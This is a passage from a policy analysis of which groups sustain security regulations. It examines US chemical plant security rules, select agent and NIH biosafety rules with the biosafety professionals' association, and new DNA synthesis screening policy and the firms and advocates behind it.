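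If the coalition had a 90% chance of winning each renewal, its chance of winning five in a row would be only 59% (0.9⁵). One defeat after four victories is therefore about what one might expect even from an influential group, so the reply is fair about July 2023.

It is less convincing about the years since. Paul could block a quick vote on his own, but the Senate could still debate the bill in the ordinary way and pass it over his objection. That would have taken several days, which the Senate did not have before its summer break but did have later. Its leaders evidently had other priorities. The 409 votes in the House showed that almost no members objected to keeping the programme, but did not show that many would give up much to save it.

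The expiry date in the House bill also mattered. Chemical Facility Security News (2023) points out that the bill originally extended the programme to 30 September 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. Congress has to pass spending bills around then, and supporters could have attached another extension to one of them. The committee changed the date to 27 July, so supporters would again have had to get an extension through the Senate as a separate bill, just before a summer break.

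Another expiring security law, which protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats, has lasted longer with the help of a temporary extension. The extension ends on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protection through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, as the chemical industry tried to do without success in 2024.

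## Biosafety professionals and the US rules on dangerous pathogens

US rules on dangerous germs come closer to testing the theory than the chemical plant rules, which lapsed without anyone formally judging that the danger had shrunk. At least every two years, officials must review the list of germs that need special controls. In December 2024 they removed three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. The professional association for the specialists who help laboratories follow the rules supported the change.

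### Two sets of rules

In 1996 Congress, worried about how easily people could obtain disease-causing organisms, told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most threatening ones and control their transfer between laboratories (*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*). In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail killed five people and made 17 others ill. Congress then restricted who could handle the listed organisms and toxins, known as select agents, and strengthened the rules again in 2002.

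A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must register with the government, and everyone with access must pass a security check. The institution names a "responsible official" who answers for compliance, and government inspectors visit. "Tier 1" agents, which officials consider most likely to cause mass casualties if misused, need stricter security.

HHS and the agriculture department jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. In July 2024 it had 236 registered institutions, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). They included 84 academic institutions, 67 state bodies and 42 companies. The program carried out 196 inspections that year. It had active security checks on 8,902 people and denied access to 18.

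The other set of rules comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Nearly 50 years ago, NIH issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different sources. Institutions must follow them to receive NIH funding. Each needs an institutional biosafety committee to review experiments, with some members from outside the institution. The committee decides how strictly a laboratory must contain the work, from biosafety level 1, for organisms that rarely make healthy people ill, to level 4, for viruses such as Ebola.

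Whether the NIH Guidelines cover an organism depends more on how scientists made it than on how dangerous it is. A researcher who puts a harmless gene for a glowing protein into a laboratory bacterium may need the committee's approval, but the guidelines don't cover growing ordinary *Salmonella*.

### The people who do the work

Most institutions that handle dangerous organisms employ a biosafety officer, who assesses risks, trains staff, inspects laboratories and prepares paperwork for the committee. At a registered institution, the officer may also be the responsible official. A 2026 policy on buying synthetic DNA adds to biosafety officers' work.

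ABSA International, the biosafety professionals' association, had more than 1,900 members in September 2025, according to its *9/9/2025 Statement* (2025). It awards two credentials, for registered and certified biosafety professionals. It is also used to dealing with regulators. Its *Position Statements, Reviews & Comments* lists more than 30 letters and statements since 2010.

Nobody keeps a national register of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. A biosafety professional who searched online for a count found an estimate of more than 1,500 laboratories and a 2022 paper that identified 148 institutions publishing research from such laboratories. The figures may be compatible, because one institution can have many laboratories.

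HHS estimates that registering to work with select agents takes a biosafety officer 12 hours a week for eight months, which costs $29,069 in wages. That is probably too low, because HHS doubled its own inspectors' wages to allow for benefits and overheads but did not do the same for the officer. Doing so would bring the cost to about $58,000. Neither figure includes the laboratory or its security. HHS says that renewing a registration takes less than ten minutes, but ongoing compliance takes much longer. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* describes how managers of high-containment laboratories organise their work to meet current requirements and those they expect later.

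Most of this money goes to the institution's own employees. The main exception is the biosafety committee, which some institutions pay an outside company to run. This suits a hospital that wants to join one gene therapy trial but has no committee of its own. The institution remains responsible for the committee, and NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) says the institution must publish the minutes on its own website rather than the company's. These companies are more like the Pentagon programme's assessors than biosafety officers are, because they sell reviews and would lose business if fewer trials needed one.

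### What the rules cost research

Scientists worried early on that the select agent rules would slow the research meant to protect people from dangerous pathogens. *Pathogen Security* cites Casadevall and Relman's warning that the rules might hinder work on treatments and vaccines, and so leave society more vulnerable.

In 2010 Dias and colleagues looked for such harm by counting scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules. They found that research on both had grown, but that each dollar of funding was producing fewer papers. The rules may have caused this by making each experiment more expensive. But federal spending on defence against biological attacks also rose steeply after 2001, which might have reduced the number of papers per dollar under any rules. The number of papers is also a poor guide to whether anyone developed a better vaccine.

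The agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) gives more specific examples in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), which is named after the law behind the rules. While *Brucella* was on the list, researchers could not in practice test vaccines by keeping vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones. Few couriers would carry samples, and those that did charged more than many laboratories could afford. APHIS also says that research on Valley fever, a fungal disease, increased after the government removed the fungus from the list in 2012.

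The rules might still be worth these costs. HHS points out that the 2001 anthrax letters cost the postal service $2 billion in lost revenue and another $3 billion to decontaminate buildings and buy equipment to sanitise mail. Preventing even one such attack would justify a lot of spending on compliance. This is a good reason to control anthrax, but it gives much weaker support for controlling *Brucella*.

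### Taking *Brucella* off the list

*Brucella* causes brucellosis, which people can catch from cattle, goats, pigs and other animals. The disease rarely kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics can treat it. HHS quotes a 2006 review that already described the bacterium's place among bioterrorism agents as "mainly of historical significance".

When HHS asked the public in 2020 about possible removals from the list, 325 of 335 comments supported removing at least one of the three species, and two favoured keeping them. A government advisory committee reviewed the comments over seven meetings that year. HHS did not formally propose the removal until January 2024, and it took effect in January 2025.

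Cattle producers, state veterinarians and animal health groups supported the removal, as did COGR, an association of research universities. The agriculture department received only two objections in 2024. One commenter wanted a better vaccine first, and the other thought officials had invented the disease as an excuse to kill bison.

ABSA International's *Comments and Recommendations for HHS/USDA Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) also supported removing all three species. ABSA asked only for guidance on how laboratories could take *Brucella* off their registrations while research was under way.

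Biosafety staff had little to lose by supporting the change. Of the 112 institutions registered for *Brucella*, 109 also held other select agents and would stay in the programme. The official advice to handle the bacteria at biosafety level 3 did not change, so laboratories would still need people who could run such a facility. If cheaper research attracts more laboratories to *Brucella*, biosafety officers could even have more work.

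Two other requests in the letter are better evidence because they would have reduced the work the rules create. ABSA asked the government to automatically drop any site that had held no select agents for three years. It also questioned a new requirement to train people who work near select agents but are not authorised to handle them, warning that this could take a lot of time and money while reducing risk little or not at all.

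### Rewriting the NIH Guidelines

NIH had loosened its guidelines before. In *Recombinant DNA Research* (2013), NIH proposed that local committees no longer review some low-risk trials that put genetic material into people. NIH (2018) proposed ending a separate review of such trials by a federal advisory committee, and ended it in 2019.

A much larger revision began in September 2025, when NIH announced plans to modernise and strengthen its oversight of biosafety. ABSA International welcomed the plan and organised its members to respond, publishing three templates for comments. Its *Comment on NIH Biosafety Modernization Listening Session* (2025) asked NIH for practical rules and for resources and training to help committees and biosafety staff apply them.

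ABSA International (2026) set out its proposals in a letter that March. In August NIH published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines, and took comments until 19 October. NIH's (2026) comparison of the draft with the current guidelines shows that the draft moves in the direction ABSA wanted on several points. The table uses NIH's "risk groups", which run from 1, for harmless organisms, to 4, for the most dangerous.

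| Subject | Current guidelines | What ABSA asked for | NIH's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pathogens | Not covered | Cover those in Risk Group 2 and above | Covers those that cause human disease |
| Routine low-risk genetic work | Much of it needs the full committee | Exempt it, or let an officer or committee member approve it | One or more committee members may approve listed types |
| Clinical trials that put genetic material into people | The committee approves all of them | Let one or more members approve standard ones | The committee approves only those with riskier products or procedures |
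| Minor laboratory accidents | Some must go to NIH | Send NIH only those that carry real risk | Institutions handle them but publish the reports |

ABSA was not solely responsible. NIH held six listening sessions and also met with professional societies, trade associations and individual committees, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Scientists had their own reasons to want fewer reviews. At a meeting with microbiologists, someone suggested giving biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments, according to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026).

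ABSA's letter includes anonymous comments from surveys of biosafety professionals, which show more disagreement than its official position. Several respondents complained that the rules made little sense. For example, a transgenic pig needs a committee meeting but a transgenic mouse doesn't, although the mouse could escape more easily. One respondent reported a committee chair's estimate that 75% of the committee's work could be handled by a single member or the biosafety officer.

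Others wanted to keep the reviews. One wrote that reducing oversight "completely takes away the power institutional safety professionals have" to ensure good practice, because researchers take the basic precautions seriously only when staff can point to the NIH Guidelines. Ten other participants endorsed this comment, making it one of the more popular. Another respondent opposed any reduction in current oversight.

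They also disagreed about clinical trials. Some considered the biosafety committee's review redundant, because the Food and Drug Administration and a hospital's ethics board already examine each trial. Others replied that those bodies protect the patients, while the committee protects the nurses and pharmacists who handle the product. The comments are not a representative survey, and a few people may have written many of them. But they are evidence against the claim that the whole profession wants more regulation, or that it wants less.

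### Income, belief and workable rules

ABSA's letter does not read like an attempt to protect income. It asked NIH to cut routine reviews, which keep committees busy, and "strongly" discouraged it from requiring advanced degrees or credentials for biosafety officers. ABSA said many people can't obtain a credential until mid-career, some can't afford one, and a small institution may need an officer only part-time. An association trying to protect its income would be expected to defend the routine reviews and ask NIH to require its credentials. Many of ABSA's members may lack the credentials, so its position could also protect them, but ABSA would still be giving up an easy way to sell more credentials and limit competition for its certified members.

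Unlike the Pentagon's assessors, who earn more from every extra assessment, biosafety officers draw a salary that stays the same whether the committee reviews 50 experiments or 500. An unnecessary review mainly takes up the officer's time. It might eventually justify hiring another officer, but respondents complained of tiny budgets and staff shortages, which suggests that institutions don't always add people when they add work.

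Some of ABSA's other requests would benefit its members financially. It wanted institutions to support and fund biosafety oversight at the same level as the committees that oversee research on people and animals. It also wanted NIH's rules to cover unmodified pathogens, certain toxins and research that NIH does not fund, which would create more work for biosafety staff.

Professional belief could also explain these requests. An unmodified pathogen can infect a laboratory worker as easily as a modified one, whoever paid for the experiment. The best sign that members' beliefs matter is that ABSA asked for wider coverage of dangerous work and less review of harmless work in the same letter. A group interested only in jobs would not have asked for less review.

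Even so, most of the reductions would give biosafety officers more authority. ABSA suggested requiring only registration for low-risk work, or approval by the biosafety officer or someone else the committee designates. For moderate-risk work, it wanted each committee to write its own criteria for quicker review, so that they reflected the officer's expertise. An officer who can approve an experiment alone has more influence than one who prepares papers for a committee. The proposal may still be a good one, because the officer may know more about containment than most of the committee.

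A wish for rules that staff can carry out explains more of ABSA's requests than either income or belief. In its 2024 letter, ABSA asked repeatedly for clearer definitions, standard forms and a checklist for closing a laboratory. In 2026 it asked for realistic deadlines and for training before new rules took effect. Schultz-Cherry, Bohn and Owens wrote to NIH in March 2025 on behalf of microbiologists, ABSA and research universities about a policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. They asked for the documents needed to comply and a contact who could answer questions, and offered to help put the policy into practice.

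### Applying the four tests

Biosafety professionals only partly pass the dependence test. Many of them would probably lose their jobs if both sets of rules ended, although laboratories would still need some of them to protect staff. Removing one organism from the list, or letting one person approve routine work, threatens few jobs. The companies that run committees depend much more on particular rules, and NIH's draft would reduce the number of trials that need their services.

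ABSA fails the advocacy test on the rules that officials proposed to relax, because it backed removing *Brucella* and asked for less review of low-risk work. It asked NIH to strengthen the committees, but NIH already planned to keep them, so ABSA was not defending a threatened rule. Nobody has seriously proposed abolishing the whole system, though the popular comment about losing power suggests that biosafety officers might resist if somebody did.

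The case also fails the alliance test, because ABSA's partners were universities and microbiologists, who have to follow the rules, rather than moral campaigners who wanted to keep them. This makes sense for in-house staff, since an officer who helps a university comply shares many of its complaints.

Nothing suggests that biosafety professionals kept *Brucella* on the list, so the case also fails the effect test. The bacteria stayed listed for almost five years after HHS received overwhelming support for removing them, and for 18 years after the review that called the threat mainly historical. Like the shoe rule at airports, the listing lasted without an organised group to defend it. To remove the bacteria, officials had to consult a committee, publish a proposal, consider comments and coordinate two departments, and there were too few *Brucella* researchers to make this urgent.

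A decision about the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin shows another way a rule can outlast the reason for it. In 2024 HHS proposed moving the bacteria out of Tier 1 while leaving the toxin there. Nine of 14 commenters agreed, three objected and two asked for clarification. HHS concluded that the bacteria did not meet the standard for Tier 1, but it kept them there. Commenters had warned that laboratories would struggle to apply different rules to the bacteria and their toxin, and HHS thought its inspectors would too.

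HHS did not name the commenters, so it is unclear whether they were biosafety staff. Two of them wanted a single set of rules for the bacteria and the toxin, and would have accepted moving both out of Tier 1. HHS still considered the toxin dangerous enough for Tier 1, so it kept the bacteria there as well.

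## DNA synthesis screening: providers, screening firms and biosecurity advocates

The select agent rules control who may keep certain dangerous germs, but laboratories can also order synthetic DNA over the internet. Many of the companies that sell it already check their orders and customers voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will make such checks a condition of selling to federally funded researchers. Five months earlier, executives at some of these companies had asked Congress to require the checks across the whole US market. Because the DNA companies and their allies want a new obligation, they look much more like the coalition Yandle described than the biosafety officers do, who had asked for less review of low-risk work.

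### How screening works

Researchers use synthetic DNA and RNA to study genes, develop vaccines and engineer crops. A customer sends a DNA provider the sequence it wants, and the provider makes and ships the molecule. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with their own benchtop synthesiser.

Screening has two parts. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and a specialist has to decide whether any flagged order is harmless. The provider also confirms who the customer is and that they have a legitimate reason for the order.

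Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) write in *Competitive Compliance* that the specialist's time generally costs more than the software. Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and Franz is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. All three favour compulsory screening. They cite an estimate that 20% of orders for synthetic DNA still go unscreened.

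### From a voluntary protocol to a federal policy

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders before any government told them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes the screening software that private developers produced a few years later. In 2009 a group of providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers. Its members account for most of the world's capacity to synthesize genes.

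*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes DNA synthesis companies' early screening to worry about misuse and to the companies' concern about their reputations and about regulation. Mehta and Hopkins both work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has long campaigned for stronger biosecurity.

The US government followed slowly, with HHS publishing voluntary guidance for providers in 2010 and completing a broader version only in 2023. The newer guidance also asks makers of benchtop machines to check their customers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework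 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework relied on providers to vouch for their own compliance.

That framework rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework and to enforce it more strictly. They finished 15 months after the deadline.

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". A supplier qualifies by sending its orders through a screener that NIST, the government's standards institute, has verified. The supplier must also check its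 customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except during limited offline use.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screeners and suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

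Privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from any supplier. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but provides no way to enforce this. The share of the market this leaves out is hard to estimate. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the government funds 75% of US life sciences research, but they also list drug companies among the main buyers of synthetic DNA, so federally funded researchers may place a much smaller share of orders.

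### The bills to cover everyone else

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would cover the private market too. S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. It differs from NSTM-6 in several ways that affect who would gain from it and how easily a later government could end it.

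| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to US customers |
| Who checks the suppliers | NIST | The bill leaves this to the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to federal funds | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |
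| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| How it could end | A later administration could withdraw it | Congress would have to repeal the law |

S. 3741 calls for a conformity assessment system, a formal procedure to show that each provider meets the standard. It would include audits and tests at random intervals. Commerce could give this work to government staff, or it could accredit private auditors, as the Pentagon did for its cybersecurity programme. Using private auditors would create a new group of firms that earn income from the rule.

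The bill's opening section describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy, but nothing in the bill would end the screening rules once that strategy exists. The chemical plant programme, by contrast, was set to lapse unless Congress voted to continue it.

A House bill, H.R. 10197, has a similar aim. According to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), members of both parties introduced it on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation, since unfinished bills die when a Congress ends in January.

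The House has passed a weaker bill, H.R. 3029, which directs NIST to develop voluntary screening standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, but their count includes letters, reports and bills that never became law, so it is better evidence of growing interest than of growing regulation.

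Large providers may face compulsory screening whatever Congress does. Legislators in California and New York have proposed state screening rules. The European Commission has proposed a law with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, which Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt in 2027. A provider that sells everywhere would probably prefer a single American standard to several state ones, much as the chemical companies did.

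### Who signed the June letter

In June 2026 two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. GEN and FAI each published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and FAI's version includes the full list of signatories. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, former defence officials and the leaders of several biosecurity groups. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) quotes Ben Brooks, who also signed, as writing that the letter brought together "some unusual bedfellows".

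Twist Bioscience was the most prominent of the DNA providers. Four of its executives signed, including James Diggans, who chairs the IGSC's board. So did senior people at three other providers, Ansa Biotechnologies, ATUM and Ribbon Bio. Quartz (2026) quotes an interview in which Diggans made the moral case that companies able to make DNA should understand what they are making and for whom.

These companies have a commercial reason too. A provider that screens voluntarily pays for software and specialists, so a rival that doesn't can charge less. The White House made the same point in the preamble to NSTM-6, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A mandate would raise those rivals' costs, but only to the level that responsible companies already bear. Some providers also fear for the industry's reputation. Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives think even a near miss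 could be devastating if the public blamed gene synthesis for it.

The letter is weaker evidence that the biggest companies are united. Hovde and colleagues write that Twist, IDT, GenScript and Thermo Fisher together control a large part of the bulk market. One IDT scientist signed the letter, but nobody from GenScript or Thermo Fisher did. These companies may still support a mandate, since the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Mehta and Hopkins write that Twist and Ginkgo supported earlier bills, and add that the details matter to the industry.

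Providers that don't yet screen would pay the most under a mandate. Mehta and Hopkins say smaller providers' screening was still inconsistent in 2024. No group seems to speak for these companies in public, perhaps because few businesses would want to campaign against screening for dangerous DNA.

### The people who sell or give away screening

Screening firms supply providers with tools to check orders and customers. Hovde and colleagues list three established commercial firms: Battelle, a large research contractor; RTX BBN, part of the defence company RTX; and Aclid, a start-up. Some offer "compliance in a box", which lets a provider outsource the whole job.

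Aclid's founder, Kevin Flyangolts, signed the June letter, but nobody from Battelle or RTX BBN did. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because Aclid's business depends on screening and the other two have plenty of other work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* includes Aclid's guide to complying with the 2024 framework. Advocates who want providers to comply have good reason to share a useful guide, but sharing it also introduces possible customers to a screening firm.

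Flyangolts also co-wrote a 2025 NIST publication comparing screening tools, which Mehta and Hopkins cite. Few people understand the subject, so NIST could hardly avoid working with those who build the tools. But NIST will soon decide which tools pass, and a firm that helps develop the tests may have an advantage in passing them.

Unlike auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Pentagon's assessors, firms that sell DNA synthesis screening have to compete with free tools. IBBIS, a non-profit organisation, offers one called the Common Mechanism, and SecureDNA offers another. Their developers have no sales to protect, although a mandate would bring them more users and could help them raise money.

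Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, is closely involved. Its co-founders signed the letter, and Tessa Alexanian, who had built the Common Mechanism, joined it on the day the White House issued NSTM-6. The next day, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) called the policy a big step forward in a post titled *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get. A group trying to build a profitable compliance industry would probably not aim to keep costs low.

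Other groups gain less. CITI Program, which sells compliance courses to universities, published a guide to NSTM-6 within a month and advised research organisations to start preparing, but it hardly depends on DNA screening because it sells courses on many other subjects. Biosafety officers will get more work but not necessarily more pay. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of an article in *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who signed the letter, expects the policy to add enormously to biosafety officers' workload.

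The AI companies don't sell DNA or screening, so they aren't bootleggers in the ordinary sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described their leaders as asking for protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. A mandate would put the cost of that protection on other companies, and might make limits on AI models seem less urgent. That is a plausible motive, but the letter contains no evidence of it. Someone who sincerely worried about AI and biological weapons would have signed for the same reason as Esvelt.

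### Would a mandate favour the largest providers?

Supporters of a mandate disagree about the risk of regulatory capture. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a mandate could entrench large providers, which can comply more easily and stand to benefit. Hovde and colleagues find this worry "largely unpersuasive". They argue that the market is too fragmented and screening too cheap for capture to be likely, and that officials can adapt the rules to small companies.

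Fragmentation is the least convincing of these reasons. The four companies that control much of the bulk market are a small group in Olson's sense, and the industry already has an organisation, the IGSC. The dozens of specialist providers would find it harder to act together, which gives the large companies an advantage in lobbying.

Hovde and colleagues argue more convincingly that, within the bulk market, economies of scale already give the leading companies a far bigger advantage over newcomers than screening costs could. The leaders therefore have less need for a rule to keep others out. Many small providers compete by making long or difficult sequences that others cannot, so they are unlikely to lose customers over a modest extra cost.

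Cost matters more, and the evidence on it is mixed. Free tools remove what might have been a large expense for a start-up. Nearly all the providers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest current cost is uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening, so a clear standard could reduce some costs. The paper's claim that many in the industry want a mandate is less reliable, because it draws on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of one.

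However, a supplier with a free tool still has to check customers' documents and pay a specialist to review flagged orders. A supplier under NSTM-6 must also file reports and keep records for eight years. Some of these costs are fixed, so they are higher per order for a small company. Hovde and colleagues use the same reasoning elsewhere in the paper when they argue that screening may be better value in the United States than in Britain because larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders.

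Suppose compliance costs every provider $200,000 a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a provider with sales of $200 million and 10% for one with sales of $2 million. If free tools and simple paperwork cut the small provider's cost to $20,000, it would spend 1% of its revenue. That is still ten times the large provider's share, but few companies would fail because of it. Whether the rule entrenches large providers depends on how much of the cost the free tools remove, and nobody will know that until NIST has written its standards.

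The third argument was that officials could adapt the rules to small companies. Hovde and colleagues suggested in January 2026 that a start-up that works closely with each customer could simply document this "built-in screening". NSTM-6, which followed ten months later, requires suppliers to use a verified screener, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative mentions no exception for small ones. S. 3741 would let providers speed up checks on established institutions and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products, but this would help large providers as much as small ones. Small providers may still get lighter treatment later, as small companies did under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only after years of lobbying.

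These arguments make it fairly unlikely that large American providers could use screening to drive out small American ones, but they apply much less to foreign competitors. Hovde and colleagues count it as a benefit that Chinese providers would have to meet US standards or lose American customers. When they wrote, only one Chinese company had attested to meeting the US framework, although others belong to the IGSC. Such a requirement has a security purpose, because the US government knows little about how Chinese providers screen, but it would also benefit American providers.

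### The promise of a new industry

Both papers treat excessive influence by providers as a bigger concern than excessive influence by screening firms. Hovde and colleagues want a mandate partly because it would send a "demand signal" to the firms. Several researchers told them they would like to sell new screening tools but found it hard to attract investors because future rules were uncertain. A mandate would reassure investors by making future sales more certain, and those investors would then have a reason to oppose repeal.

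Advocates have openly sought this kind of stability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to put the requirement into law so that "policy whiplash" between administrations would not undermine the market incentives to screen. This reasoning closely resembles Patashnik's finding that reforms last when people make investments that depend on them. An advocate who believes that screening prevents pandemics will see this as good policy design, but it would make the requirement just as durable if screening did not prevent them.

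Mehta and Hopkins go further and recommend tax incentives, export credit and a NIST certificate to help screening firms, nearly all of which are American, build an export industry. They compare the firms to American drug-testing companies, which grew because of strict rules at home and then found customers in other countries.

They also present the screening industry as a protection against regulatory capture, since a small provider can hire a screening firm instead of building an expensive system of its own. This is a good answer to the worry about large providers, but it subsidises screening firms, which are potential bootleggers too. If the industry exported successfully, members of Congress would have an economic reason to keep strict rules at home, whatever they thought of the danger.

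Competition among screening firms would limit the problem but not remove it. If new firms can enter freely, each firm will have less to lose from repeal, as with auditors when their number is not capped. But the firms would still share an interest in the mandate, because many of their customers would come from it.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that a mandate introduced too soon, without reliable ways to measure whether screening tools work, could become a compliance exercise with little security value. Firms selling screening would earn as much from a useless check as from a useful one, so the quality of NIST's tests may matter more to the public than to those firms.

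### Whether screening is worth the cost

The main estimate of costs and benefits comes from a British analysis published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Hovde and colleagues report its finding that compulsory screening in the UK would produce about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, by making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely. The analysis uses the British government's standard method and assumes that the mandate covers all synthetic DNA and RNA above a set length.

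Nobody can measure how likely these incidents are, or how many of them screening would prevent. The analysis found that a mandate was good value under most reasonable assumptions. With a benefit-cost ratio of 3.5, the benefits could be 71% lower and still cover the costs. Hovde and colleagues expect a broadly similar result in the United States, but they wrote before the White House issued NSTM-6, so they could not include the cost of its testing and record-keeping.

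The estimate also shows roughly how far the perceived danger would have to fall before screening outlived its purpose. If officials thought the danger was half as great, the benefit would still be £1.75 for each £1, and keeping the rule would need no special explanation. If they thought it was a tenth as great, the benefit would be 35 pence for each £1. Keeping the mandate then would be much better evidence that someone was protecting it.

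### A constituency that is still forming

Few organisations yet depend on compulsory screening. The US market for synthetic DNA was worth $1.6 billion in 2024, according to market research cited by Hovde and colleagues. If providers spent 1% of that on commercial screening, screening firms would share $16 million a year, compared with the more than $400 million in fees that accountants could lose under the SEC's 2026 proposal. In the same forecast, the DNA market reaches $9.3 billion by 2034, and 1% of that would be $93 million. Aclid probably depends on a mandate already, but Battelle and RTX BBN do not. Large providers would keep nearly all their business without one.

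The companies have clearly advocated for regulation, but they have mostly asked for a wider rule. Unless the existing rule was in danger, this doesn't show that they help regulation last. It arguably was in danger in June 2026, since the 2024 framework had lost its original legal basis and its replacement was ten months late. But Trump had ordered officials to strengthen the rule, and the signatories asked for a new law rather than defending the old framework. None of the screening firms or providers has yet had to resist a serious attempt at repeal.

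Screening does best on the alliance test. Twist and Aclid signed the same letter as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's president and the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Smith and Yandle describe coalitions that a politician brings together, but here two think tanks did the organizing. In Sharp County the churches were uneasy about the liquor stores' money, whereas many biosecurity advocates openly want screening firms to prosper. The firms and advocates might defend the rule together if anyone attacked it, but so far they have only campaigned to extend it.

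It is too early to judge the effect, because nobody in authority has concluded that the danger has fallen, and advances in AI have made many officials more worried. The closest thing to a test came in 2025, when Trump withdrew Biden's order but kept the idea of screening. Companies' lobbying may have helped, but politicians had their own reasons to support screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out that the administration's AI Action Plan also supported it, and that members of both parties had introduced bills.

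Three weeks after the June letter, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted it in a letter to the head of the White House science office. NSTM-6 came out in November, but Trump's order had required such a policy a year before the June letter. The signatories mainly asked for a law covering every provider, and Congress had not passed one.

### What could make the rule harder to remove

Free screening tools should keep the constituency for the rule small by taking customers from commercial firms. They could still help the rule to last, because a provider that can comply cheaply has little reason to campaign against it. The Pentagon's programme, by contrast, ran into trouble when small contractors faced bills of perhaps $150,000. But free tools need funding for maintenance, and if their funders moved on to other causes, providers might have to buy from commercial firms, which would then have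 a much larger stake in keeping the rule.

Government testing has a similar effect. Because NIST will verify the screeners itself, NSTM-6 does not create a group of private assessors like the hundred or so companies that fought to keep the Pentagon's assessments. But NIST's approval will be valuable, particularly if few screeners have it. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer whom 王 quotes, says the agency has a great deal to do in a short time. If it approves only two or three screeners by October 2027, those few will have the federally funded market to themselves for a while. Much like the 50 accredited auditors, they would have an asset that repeal would destroy. A long delay could instead lead officials to postpone the requirement or hire private testers.

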